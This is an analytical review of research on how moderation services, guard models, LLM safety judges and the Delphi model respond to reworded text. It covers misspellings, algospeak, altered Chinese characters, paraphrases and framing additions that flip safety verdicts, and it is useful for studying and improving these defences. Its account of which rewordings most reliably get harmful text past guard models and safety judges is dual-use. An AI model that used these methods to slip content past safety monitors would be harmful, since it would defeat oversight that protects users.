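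*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It dropped reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, and adapted the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

### Audits of commercial services

An audit measures how a deployed service handles a large body of text. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five moderation services available to websites. They used four research data sets, which they aimed to balance between hateful and non-hateful texts. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit and written by people. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen contain more implicit hate, which uses stereotypes or hints instead of slurs. Much of ToxiGen is machine-generated.

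In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of harmless texts the service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful texts it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments (50,000 texts) | HateXplain (14,000) | SBIC (33,000) | ToxiGen (7,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
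| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

OpenAI's 33.2% miss rate on ToxiGen may be a misprint. The audit also gives an accuracy of 70.3% for that test, which, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, implies that the service missed about 54% of the hateful ones. At 33.2%, OpenAI's service would look much better than Amazon's at finding implicit hate, but at 54% the two would be about level.

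Perspective's results varied greatly between data sets. It did well on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had published itself, but missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. The threshold for flagging a text was partly responsible. The audit also reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, although its accuracy was only 61.6%. It therefore ranked the texts fairly well but scored most of the hateful ones too low to be flagged, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

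Google's service, by contrast, flagged too many harmless texts. When the auditors gave it 200 hateful and 200 harmless ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, it flagged 385 of the 400. Across the board, the services often missed hate aimed at disabled people and were especially likely to flag harmless texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people.

To find out why, two of the auditors read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. They also used SHAP, a method that masks words in many combinations to estimate how much each contributes to the score. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the false negatives, depending on the service, and altered spelling for at most 3%. Most people who wrote these texts probably had no moderation filter to evade, so the low share for altered spelling doesn't show that misspelling is a weak attack. The results suggest that the services miss a lot of hate even when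 nobody disguises the words.

The auditors judged that 13% of Perspective's false positives were hateful after all and that 11% of its false negatives were not, so the reported error rates include some mistakes in the data sets' labels.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, the filter that the streaming site Twitch offers for live chat. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they sent messages to private test channels with filtering set to maximum. AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages overall, and only 6% to 7% of those in two data sets of implicit hate. The 22% figure depends on the choice of material, which included texts written to fool a classifier, but AutoMod also caught only 19% of the real comments in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) that every annotator had called offensive.

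AutoMod, Twitch's moderation tool, relies heavily on slurs to detect offensive comments. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had passed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then flagged all of them. They also had a language model write harmless sentences, some of them educational, around 20 sensitive terms. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a medium setting and 98.5% at the maximum, although Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words in an empowering context. When the team altered the spelling of 50 offensive terms in six ways, detection fell from 100% to as low as 4%, depending on the alteration. For a few very common slurs, AutoMod recognised every alteration except writing the word backwards.

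An audit, like the attacks on Perspective, shows only how a service behaved when it was tested. Hartmann and Oueslati's team ran their main tests in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them that summer, but several of the companies don't disclose which model or version their service uses.

A company may have a good detector but too few moderators, so high error rates alone don't explain why hate remains on a platform. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports an audit of Twitter in which researchers labelled tweets by hand under the platform's own policy, tested automated detectors, and simulated how many human moderators were needed to reduce users' exposure to hate.

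### Identity terms and dialect

Classifiers also rely on surface cues when nobody is trying to fool them. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw published a way to measure a classifier's bias towards particular terms. They used templates to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, so that researchers could change the group named in a sentence without changing anything else.

Hartmann and colleagues used 25,738 sentence pairs based on these templates and another 9,190 based on HateXplain. For each pair, they calculated:

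D = f(sentence with the majority term) − f(sentence with the minority term)

A negative D means the service gave a higher hate score to the sentence about the minority. D averaged −0.24 for "gay", so using that word raised the score by about a quarter of the full scale. The average was −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ category. The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences, because hateful sentences already score high, so their scores have less room to rise.

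The effect varied between minorities. Terms for Latin American people usually scored slightly lower than "white", and the OpenAI service showed the least bias overall. Training data could explain these differences. In HateXplain, 85% of sentences containing the tested minority terms were labeled as hate. A classifier trained on similar data can predict most labels correctly from the term alone, but it will then flag people who use the same word to describe themselves.

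Dialect can also mislead a classifier. Hartmann's team cites Maarten Sap and colleagues, who found that features of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate speech labels than features of what they call White-aligned English. In the audit, the readers attributed 5% to 7% of the false positives from four of the services to dialect, and 1% of those from Google's.

These errors are hard to find with ordinary tests. If human raters mistake friendly dialect for abuse, the mistake goes into both the training labels and the test labels, and a classifier that repeats it counts as correct. Swapping identity terms avoids part of this problem, because two sentences that differ only in a neutral group name should get nearly the same score, however the raters labeled them.

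### Spellings collected from users

Attack programs such as TextBugger use rules to generate misspellings, but people may write different ones. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) searched 18 million sentences from nine collections, including hateful comments from Reddit and news sites, and extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings.

ANTHRO groups words by sound. It builds on Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames, which keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO extends Soundex to recognise lookalikes such as "0" for "o" and "@" for "a". It then keeps pairs of words that share a sound code and are only a few letter changes apart, such as "demokRATs" and "democrats" or "dirrrty" and "dirty".

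The team generated variants of more than 3,000 offensive words and looked for them in 34 million news comments that they hadn't used for the extraction. They found 7.1% of TextBugger's machine-made variants, compared with 55.7% of ANTHRO's. They also tested variants of five common offensive words on Reddit, where 51.6% of TextBugger's and 82.4% of ANTHRO's had each been used by at least 50 people. TextBugger's success against Perspective shows what a program could get past the classifier, but it's a poor guide to what users type.

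ANTHRO's human spellings were as effective against classifiers as TextBugger's changes, and harder to clean up. Both methods succeeded about 80% of the time, averaged over three data sets and two language models trained to detect abuse. Software that removed accents, converted lookalike characters and corrected spelling reduced TextBugger's success rate to 66.3% and ANTHRO's to 73.7%. Spelling correctors are designed for common typing errors, but people also repeat letters, add hyphens or change capitals for effect. Readers who compared the altered texts thought ANTHRO's preserved the meaning better and looked more like human writing.

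The same study found that Perspective's score dropped far more when a program searched for the most damaging spellings than when words were replaced at random. On 200 toxic comments, Perspective scored 0.95 before any alteration. Le and colleagues call this measure precision, but since every comment was toxic, it appears to be the share that Perspective flagged. Replacing a random quarter of the words with human spellings lowered the score to 0.90, and replacing half lowered it to 0.82. When the program could choose spellings from both ANTHRO and TextBugger, the score fell to 0.12.

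In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) built a human-checked test set from altered spellings written by people. They report that these spellings differ in kind from those in earlier algorithm-generated toxic data sets. This is consistent with Le and colleagues' finding of little overlap between TextBugger's variants and real news comments. The set can test both how well programs restore the normal spelling and how well they understand the altered one.

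Collections like these can't show how often users get past a filter, because people may write "democRATs" as an insult without thinking about moderation. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a database of human spellings, therefore separates altered text in general from adversarial examples, which must also change a classifier's output. The collections also leave out some of the most successful evasions. ANTHRO starts with a known word and looks for others that sound like it, so it will miss a new word for the same thing, even if thousands of people use it.

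### Coded vocabulary

Users also replace forbidden words with different ones, such as "unalive" for "kill", a practice known as algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes it as a response to automated moderation, in which the writer wants a wide audience to understand the message but the filter to miss it. It therefore differs from a private code, which is meant only for insiders.

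A spelling corrector doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help with TextBugger's whole-word replacements. The audit by Hartmann and colleagues gives some idea of the scale of a related problem, hate speech that refers to a group by an indirect or unfamiliar name. Such references accounted for 15% of the hate speech Amazon missed, 12% of what OpenAI missed, and 8% to 9% for the other three services. These figures include only names that the two readers recognised.

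Writers who use algospeak face a trade-off, since a more obscure code is harder to detect but also harder to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* measures this by testing whether language models can recover the meaning of altered text and whether they notice a policy violation. The experiments showed a consistent range in which the models could still understand the text but no longer flagged it. The range could be different for human readers, particularly those who already know the code.

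## Language-model detectors and guard models given reworded text

In tests from 2025 and 2026, a few large language models gave nearly the same verdicts when someone reworded a message, but others changed many of theirs. They did so even though large language models learn from far more text than the comments Jigsaw used to train Perspective, and much of that text contains negation, slang and misspellings. Neither a model's size nor its age reliably predicted how well it did.

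### Paraphrases that change a guard model's verdict

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested small and large versions of three guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each model gives a chatbot's reply a safety score p between 0 and 1, and the reply passes if p is at least 0.5. Unlike a high Perspective score, a high p means the text is safe. In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41 and counted as unsafe.

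The main test used prompts from ToxiGen, the collection of mostly implicit hate. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, wrote the replies, paraphrased them, and then judged which paraphrases had kept the meaning. It did not use the guard models' scores when writing the paraphrases, so the test involved almost no search for wordings that would fool the guard models.

The filter for meaning was weaker than the paper suggests. Pinneri and Louizos report that it was over 90% precise when checked against human ratings of 1,379 sentence pairs. But their appendix gives a precision of 64% at the setting they used, and over 90% only at a setting that rejected more than nine in ten true paraphrases. Only about a quarter of the rated pairs were close in meaning, however. A model asked to paraphrase probably produces a higher share, so fewer bad pairs would have got through in the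 experiment itself.

The label flip rate is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase falls on the other side of the 0.5 threshold, so it rises with the number of paraphrases. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 7% chance of changing the verdict, the label flip rate would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The paper doesn't give the number of paraphrases per reply, so readers can't use its figures to calculate the chance that a single paraphrase changes the verdict.

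Pinneri and Louizos split the results by the score of the original reply. A tiny change in score can flip the label of a reply that scores 0.48, but a reply that scores 0.10 flips only if its score moves by 0.40, which is a more serious inconsistency. The table gives the percentage of labels that flipped in each group.

| Guard model | Parameters | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
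|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 8 billion | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 2 billion | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

The figures for confidently unsafe replies may be based on very few replies. The paper gives no counts, but 35.71% is 5 out of 14, 38.9% is 7 out of 18, and 53.12% is 17 out of 32, though multiples of these fractions would also fit. If the first figure is 5 out of 14, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%, so the table isn't enough to tell which guard model is most consistent. The confidently safe group must be much larger, because a rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 replies.

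This imbalance also helps explain why the unsafe column is so much higher. When a model rates nearly everything safe, the few low scores will include some that are low only because of an unlucky choice of words, and most paraphrases of those replies will score higher. The study has no human labels for the replies, so it can't show whether the first verdict or the changed one was correct.

Some changed verdicts may well be justified. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 on the larger Llama Guard, and the paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90. The paraphrase sounds like ordinary security advice and no longer excludes everyone.

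A smaller test avoids this problem because people wrote and checked the rewordings, all of which were refusals to answer. The researchers paired them with many prompts. The larger Llama Guard gave every wording an average score above 0.95. But for 12 of the 19 alternative wordings, the score on at least one prompt differed by more than 0.9 from that of the original refusal. Llama Guard's errors on refusals therefore seem to be rare but very large.

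### Training for consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos also propose a remedy that needs no human labels. They take a reply's n paraphrases, choose a common target score p̂, and train the guard model to bring each paraphrase's score pᵢ closer to it by minimising this loss:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

Using the mean of the paraphrases' scores as the training target pushed scores upwards, so the models became more consistent partly by calling more text safe. Their accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell. The researchers therefore made the target depend on how the scores are spread. They convert the scores to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and check which side has the longer tail. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th, and if the spread is roughly even, it is the 40th.

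Suppose five paraphrases score 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.60 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.35, but the two high scores form a long upper tail, so the method sets the target at 0.10. Training then pulls the two high scores down towards 0.10. The method assumes that the main cluster is right, so if a guard model wrongly rates most paraphrases of a hateful reply as safe, training will pull the remaining scores up.

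Pinneri and Louizos report that training lowered the label flip rate by about 58% on average across the six models, and that accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1 to 3 percentage points for five of them. The 58% figure is hard to interpret because it weights the three score groups equally despite their very different sizes, and because replies can move between groups.

The paper's temperature-scaling results show how misleading these groups can be. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T. When T is 5, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.39, but no score crosses 0.5, so every verdict stays the same. Yet the smaller ShieldGemma's label flip rate fell from 53% to 0% for confidently unsafe replies and from 51% to 3% for ambiguous ones, only because replies had changed groups.

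Splitting the replies only at the 0.5 threshold gives more reliable results. The table shows percentage label flip rates before and after training.

| Guard model | First rated unsafe, before | After | First rated safe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 59.1 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 79.5 | 36.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 79.7 | 65.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
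| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 67.4 | 46.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 59.4 | 35.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 63.6 | 33.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

Training made unsafe verdicts more stable in all six models but made safe verdicts less stable in five. Because far more replies were rated safe, the total number of flips may have risen for some models.

The researchers then reworded replies in styles absent from the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. Before training, these rewordings flipped the labels of between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe replies, far more than ordinary paraphrases had. Training lowered the flip rate for confidently unsafe replies in every model, but raised it for confidently safe replies in three of the six models.

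### Chinese text with altered characters

General-purpose language models can also act as toxicity classifiers when someone gives them a definition and asks for a verdict. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested nine such models on altered Chinese text. They took 2,533 toxic sentences from an existing data set and changed the offensive words in eight ways:

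- replacing a character with one that looks similar, for example by dropping part of it
- splitting a character into its components, so that 精 becomes 米青
- using traditional characters instead of simplified ones
- writing only the first letter of each syllable in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese
- writing the whole word in pinyin
- replacing characters with others that sound the same
- changing the order of the characters
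- replacing characters with emoji

The team chose the changes without consulting the models and altered fewer than 30% of the characters on average. Four native speakers rated the results for readability from 1 to 5, and the team discarded sentences that scored below 3, leaving 20,087 altered texts with an average rating of 3.9.

The table gives the percentage of toxic texts that four of the models detected when the instructions were in Chinese. The average covers all eight types of change.

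| Model | Unaltered | Average, altered | Same sound | Pinyin initials | Similar look | Traditional characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 91.8 | 70.1 | 48.6 | 57.1 | 67.7 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 81.3 | 72.6 | 49.0 | 55.7 | 66.5 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 39.0 | 41.7 | 59.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 79.1 | 85.9 | 94.9 |

GPT-4o's average detection rate fell by only 9 percentage points, partly because it detected more toxic texts when they were in traditional characters or full pinyin than when they were unaltered. Homophones, which are characters that sound the same, lowered its detection rate by 32 points and were the hardest type for eight of the nine models. Alibaba's Qwen-turbo held up best overall, but the other Chinese models had no clear advantage over the American ones. The study doesn't give a false positive rate for each model,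 so some of Qwen-turbo's lead could come from flagging more text of every kind.

Homophones are difficult for a language model because it receives neither the sounds nor the shapes of characters. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (characters or short sequences of characters) and gives each one an ID number. The model has learned a list of numbers, called a vector, for each ID. 歪瓜裂枣 (roughly, "ugly people") and 外挂列早 (which is meaningless) are both pronounced "wai gua lie zao", so a Chinese reader can sound out the second and recover the first. But their characters have different IDs, and the IDs contain no information about pronunciation. A model can learn the connection only from other text, such as dictionaries or posts that use the same substitution.

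The same applies to characters that look alike. Removing the three strokes for water from 池 ("pond") leaves 也 ("also"). A reader can see that the strokes are missing, but the tokeniser gives the two characters different IDs.

New IDs alone don't cause the failure, since traditional characters also have different IDs from simplified ones but did little harm. Models have probably seen plenty of text in both scripts and learned that 樂 and 乐 mean the same thing. Human readers gave homophones an average readability score of 4.2, so unreadable text doesn't easily explain the models' poor results. Pinyin initials are less clear evidence because "SR" can stand for either "kill someone" or "birthday", and readers gave this type only 3.5.

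The language of the instructions also affected detection. With English instructions, GPT-4o detected 77.3% of unaltered text, only slightly less than with Chinese instructions, but 44.3% of altered text. Switching the instructions from Chinese to English therefore lowered its average detection rate more than altering the characters had.

Yang and colleagues tried to improve detection by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, by training it further on 10 examples. Its detection rate rose to between 95% and 99% on the three types of altered text they checked, but the share of harmless texts it flagged also rose, from 2.7% to 30.6%. One of these was a post that admired someone for running five kilometres a day. Putting examples in the prompt worked better, raising detection to between 87% and 92% and the false positive rate only to 4.0%. But native speakers found that the model still misinterpreted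 between 30% and 73% of the altered texts they checked, depending on the type, so it seems to have learned to treat odd spelling as suspicious without learning what it means.

### Indirect insults and the models of 2026

*Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Chinese texts that expressed hostility indirectly and also contained altered characters. The results include only texts independently judged toxic. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 78.7% of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 68.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 67.8%. Indirect wording caused most of the difficulty, and altered characters added only about one percentage point to the average miss rate across the study's seven detectors.

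These texts were meant to be hard, but the same three models also missed between 47% and 68% of the toxic texts in an ordinary data set of offensive Chinese comments. Their miss rates were 10 to 22 percentage points higher on the hard texts. The high miss rates on ordinary comments suggest that the models were using a narrower definition of toxicity than the people who labelled the comments.

The study also tested the models on a sample of the altered texts from Yang's benchmark. GPT-5.4 missed 58.5% of them, Claude 49.5% and Gemini 43.5%. In the earlier study, GPT-4o missed 27% with Chinese instructions and 56% with English ones. These results don't show that detection has got worse, because the two teams used different set-ups and changing the language of the instructions alone shifted GPT-4o's result by almost 30 points.

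Kang and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they tested detectors on the same texts. The commercial moderation services of Tencent and Baidu missed about 88% of the sample from Yang's benchmark, so all three general-purpose models did much better. But larger models did not always do better than smaller ones. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, missed 31.9% of that sample and 46.7% of the indirect insults, smaller shares than any of the three leading American models missed. The comparison includes no false positive rates, so Qwen3-8B may also flag more harmless text.

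### Language models as safety judges

AI developers also use language models as safety judges, which decide whether another model's reply is harmful. If a judge's verdicts depend on writing style, a model can appear safer or more dangerous than it is.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels and agreed with them in at least 99% of cases. We can therefore be much more confident that a changed verdict is an error here than in the guard-model tests that used machine-filtered paraphrases.

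Bullet points made little difference, but stories caused three of the four judges to miss more harmful replies. The number missed, out of 50, rose from 6 to 18 for the judge from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and from 25 to 35 for ShieldGemma. For WildGuard, another open guard model, the results table shows a rise from 1 to 6. Llama Guard 3 missed 1 instead of 2, but flagged three more harmless replies as harmful. With only 50 replies of each kind, differences of a few replies could be due to chance.

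Llama Guard's good result here is compatible with its high label flip rates in Pinneri and Louizos's study. Eiras and colleagues tried one rewrite per style, while a label flip rate counts a reply if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict. The texts also differed. Most of the harmful replies in the judge test complied with dangerous requests, and such replies may be easier to recognise than implicit hate.

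Judges can also struggle with replies unlike those their developers used for validation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on replies from several language models under different kinds of attack, and reports accuracy close to chance in many cases. But another judge had already rated all 6,642 replies in the data set as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The figures therefore describe difficult cases and cannot be compared with accuracy on an ordinary test set. The paper also cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), who found that an apologetic opening could shift a judge's preference between replies by up to 98%.

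Some newer judges give much steadier verdicts. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added fixed text before or after each of 600 replies. Some additions made harmful replies sound responsible, and others made refusals sound dangerous. Since each reply was still there word for word, the correct verdict should have stayed the same. They also measured each judge's noise floor, meaning how often its verdict varied when it received the same unaltered reply three times.

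Adding text to replies changed at most 1.2% of the correct verdicts from OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which was below its noise floor of 1.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as stable, with a maximum of 1.8%. GPT-4o-mini changed up to 19.9% of its correct verdicts, depending on the added text, against a noise floor of 0.5%. Llama Guard 4 changed up to 12.3%, and it misjudged almost all of those replies again in every repeat of the test. The addition with the largest effect differed from judge to judge, and the one that most affected GPT-4o-mini had less than half as much effect on Llama Guard 4.

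Additions that made a new claim, for instance about the purpose of the reply, had the largest effects. Additions that changed only the tone altered about 2% of the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% for the other language models. Two annotators checked a sample that included 100 changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors. In the other 10, the original label was wrong.

GPT-4o-mini's weakness depended heavily on its instructions. The original prompt already told it to judge content and not tone, but a shorter prompt that told it to ignore framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content reduced the worst rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. Zhou and colleagues tested nine hand-written additions, and apart from the guard models their judges were small or mid-sized. Their results don't show how the largest models would respond, or whether the shorter prompt would still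 work if someone searched for an addition that defeats it.

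## Delphi's verdicts on reworded questions

Moral-judgment models can be as sensitive to wording as toxicity classifiers and safety judges, but their errors are harder to establish because people often disagree about the right verdict. Members of the public, outside researchers and Delphi's developers have all tested the model with varied questions and formed rather different impressions of its reliability.

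### The Ask Delphi demonstration

Delphi's public demonstration, a website called Ask Delphi, opened on 14 October 2021. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) report in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that social media users began posting flawed verdicts almost immediately, and that the developers changed the website to make clear that Delphi was only a research demonstration. The developers also updated the software to stop it from producing racist and sexist judgments. A disclaimer on the site told people not to use the output as advice.

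The developers also removed a mode that compared two actions. In an example from their paper, Delphi rated "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger". Talat, Blix and colleagues point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that the first phrase is ambiguous, because the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim is holding. The verdict makes sense only if the cheeseburger is the weapon.

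Other errors are clearer. Jiang and colleagues list "mass genocide for greater good" among the subjects of user queries that Delphi got wrong. The pleasant phrase at the end may have outweighed the word "genocide", much as the classifiers that Gröndahl's team tested missed hateful sentences when friendly words were added.

Some verdicts changed after the updates. News articles reported that an early version answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", but version 1.0.4 answered the same words with "It's acceptable". Only the model changed, so this isn't inconsistency under rewording. It's also unclear whether the update corrected an error. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal in all or most cases. The poll measured views on legality rather than morality, so it doesn't settle which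 answer better matched American opinion.

The published examples prove that Delphi made serious errors, but not how often it made them. By 2022, the demonstration had received more than four million queries. An error rate of 1% would have produced at least 40,000 wrong verdicts, and a rate of 10% at least 400,000. Either is more than people could have posted. Users could also try several wordings and share only the most shocking result, which amounts to a manual search for errors by a very large number of people.

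Delphi's accuracy was above 90% on held-out Norm Bank items, but Fraser and colleagues report 84.3% on a harder test set from another source, where Delphi only had to separate bad actions from all others. Neither figure shows whether the errors came from a question's wording or its subject.

### Questionnaires in ten wordings

Fraser and colleagues wanted to know whether Delphi had learned any general moral principles from its many separate examples. They adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use with people:

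- The Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale has 44 items about what makes an action right or wrong. It measures how much weight someone gives to social ties, individual rights and religion or purity.
- The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.
- The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine items. Some measure impartial beneficence, the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally, and others measure instrumental harm, the belief that harming someone can be justified by a greater good.

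People answer these on scales with six or seven points, but Delphi has only three answers: 1 for good or agree, −1 for bad or disagree, and 0 for neutral. The researchers therefore wrote ten prompts for each item on the first scale and for half of the Moral Foundations items. Five asked whether the action was right or wrong, and five asked whether the consideration was relevant to morality. A prompt earned one point if Delphi answered as someone who valued the principle would, half a point if it answered neutrally, and nothing otherwise.

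The table shows the scoring for one item, about actions that are religious traditions, with the prompts shortened.

| Prompt | Answer if the principle matters | Delphi's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action on its own | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| It can never be wrong | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| It may be wrong | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| It may be right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It can never be right | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Tradition should strongly influence moral judgment | 1 | −1 | 0 |
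| Tradition should not influence moral judgment | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tradition is relevant | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tradition is not relevant | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tradition is the most important factor | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The total is 3.5 out of 10. Most of the lost points come from the last five prompts, where Delphi's answers agree with one another and treat tradition as irrelevant. But Delphi also rejected both "It can never be wrong" and "It may be wrong", one of which must be true.

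In early tests on the second half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Delphi accepted every statement and rejected almost every direct negation, so its answers couldn't show which principles mattered more. The researchers switched to milder opposing statements, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history", and counted how consistently Delphi rejected them. Delphi handled direct negation much better than Perspective, perhaps partly because Delphi was trained on hundreds of thousands of reversed judgments.

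Delphi handled qualifying words oddly. It nearly always accepted statements of the form "Sometimes I am proud of my country", but it also accepted the same statements without "sometimes". This is logically sound, since someone who is always proud is also sometimes proud, but Delphi's answers did not reflect that people usually take "sometimes" to mean "not always".

For the utilitarianism scale, Fraser and colleagues turned each item into an action and the corresponding failure to act. Delphi approved of sacrificing your own leg to save a life, but was neutral about not sacrificing it. It classed torturing an innocent person to stop a deadly bomb as wrong, but not torturing the person as neutral, with the comment "It's expected". The researchers link this pattern to the common view that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The pattern could also arise if Delphi gave less definite answers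 to any sentence containing "not".

### Contradictions and overall consistency

Fraser and colleagues found contradictions besides the one about religious tradition. Delphi rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and the claim that such an action may be wrong. In their scoring example about betraying one's group, Delphi accepted that betrayal was the most important factor in moral judgment but rejected the statement that it should strongly influence moral judgment.

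The researchers also compared different statements of the same principle. Actions that follow religious tradition scored 3.5 out of 10, whereas actions that accord with scripture scored 10. The researchers count this as an inconsistency because both statements measure the importance of religion. But a person could consistently hold both views, and many Protestants give scripture far more authority than tradition. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of a wording problem than the results for the pairs of opposite claims.

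The team then tried short stories from psychology experiments. In the trolley problem, a runaway streetcar will kill five workers unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Delphi answered "It's ok" to pulling the switch, although it had not supported instrumental harm in any questionnaire item. When the only way to stop the streetcar was to push a large man off a bridge, Delphi answered "It's not ok". It also called sacrificing one person wrong in all eight other dilemmas the team tried.

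People also tend to find the push less acceptable than the switch, so the difference between these two verdicts isn't necessarily an error. Fraser and colleagues suggest that the more violent wording of "push him" may have affected the result. Their test can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of physical force, because the two stories differ in both.

Delphi did worse on behaviour that is merely unusual. Out of 16 stories about breaches of social convention, it called 11 wrong and none discretionary. One story was about a man putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people had rated such behaviour only 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi also condemned all five stories about disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating their dog after a car had killed it. The team had expected it to accept these acts because its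 questionnaire answers had emphasised individual rights.

Delphi's developers deliberately mixed moral and social norms in the training data. Jiang and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that the two are clearly distinct, and Delphi's negative class includes answers such as "it's rude" and "it's gross". This may explain why Delphi treated odd manners as wrong, but it hardly justifies classifying ketchup on a salad as negative.

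Despite these exceptions, Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi had learned a "surprisingly consistent ethical framework". On the first scale, it ranked autonomy first, divinity second and community last for both right and wrong actions. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, care and fairness scored higher than authority, purity and loyalty, which fits the high score for autonomy. Delphi's answers fully supported impartial beneficence and gave no support to instrumental harm, and its answers to the eight additional dilemmas were consistent with the result on instrumental harm.

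Delphi's answers to several questionnaires resemble the views of young, liberal, well-educated Westerners, who also provided most of its training judgments. Random answers would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so Delphi must have learned more than a collection of unrelated verdicts.

A consistent average is compatible with many inconsistent answers. Suppose a model favours autonomy and gives little weight to community, but awkward wording reverses one in five of its answers at random. Its expected score would then be 0.8 for autonomy and 0.2 for community. With about 150 prompts per principle, the standard error of each score would be:

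√(0.8 × 0.2 / 150) ≈ 0.03

The questionnaire would rank autonomy first almost every time, even though 20% of individual answers were wrong. Fraser and colleagues used several wordings to reduce the effect of such errors. This is a sensible way to identify general tendencies, but someone who asks Delphi a single question gets an answer with no averaging.

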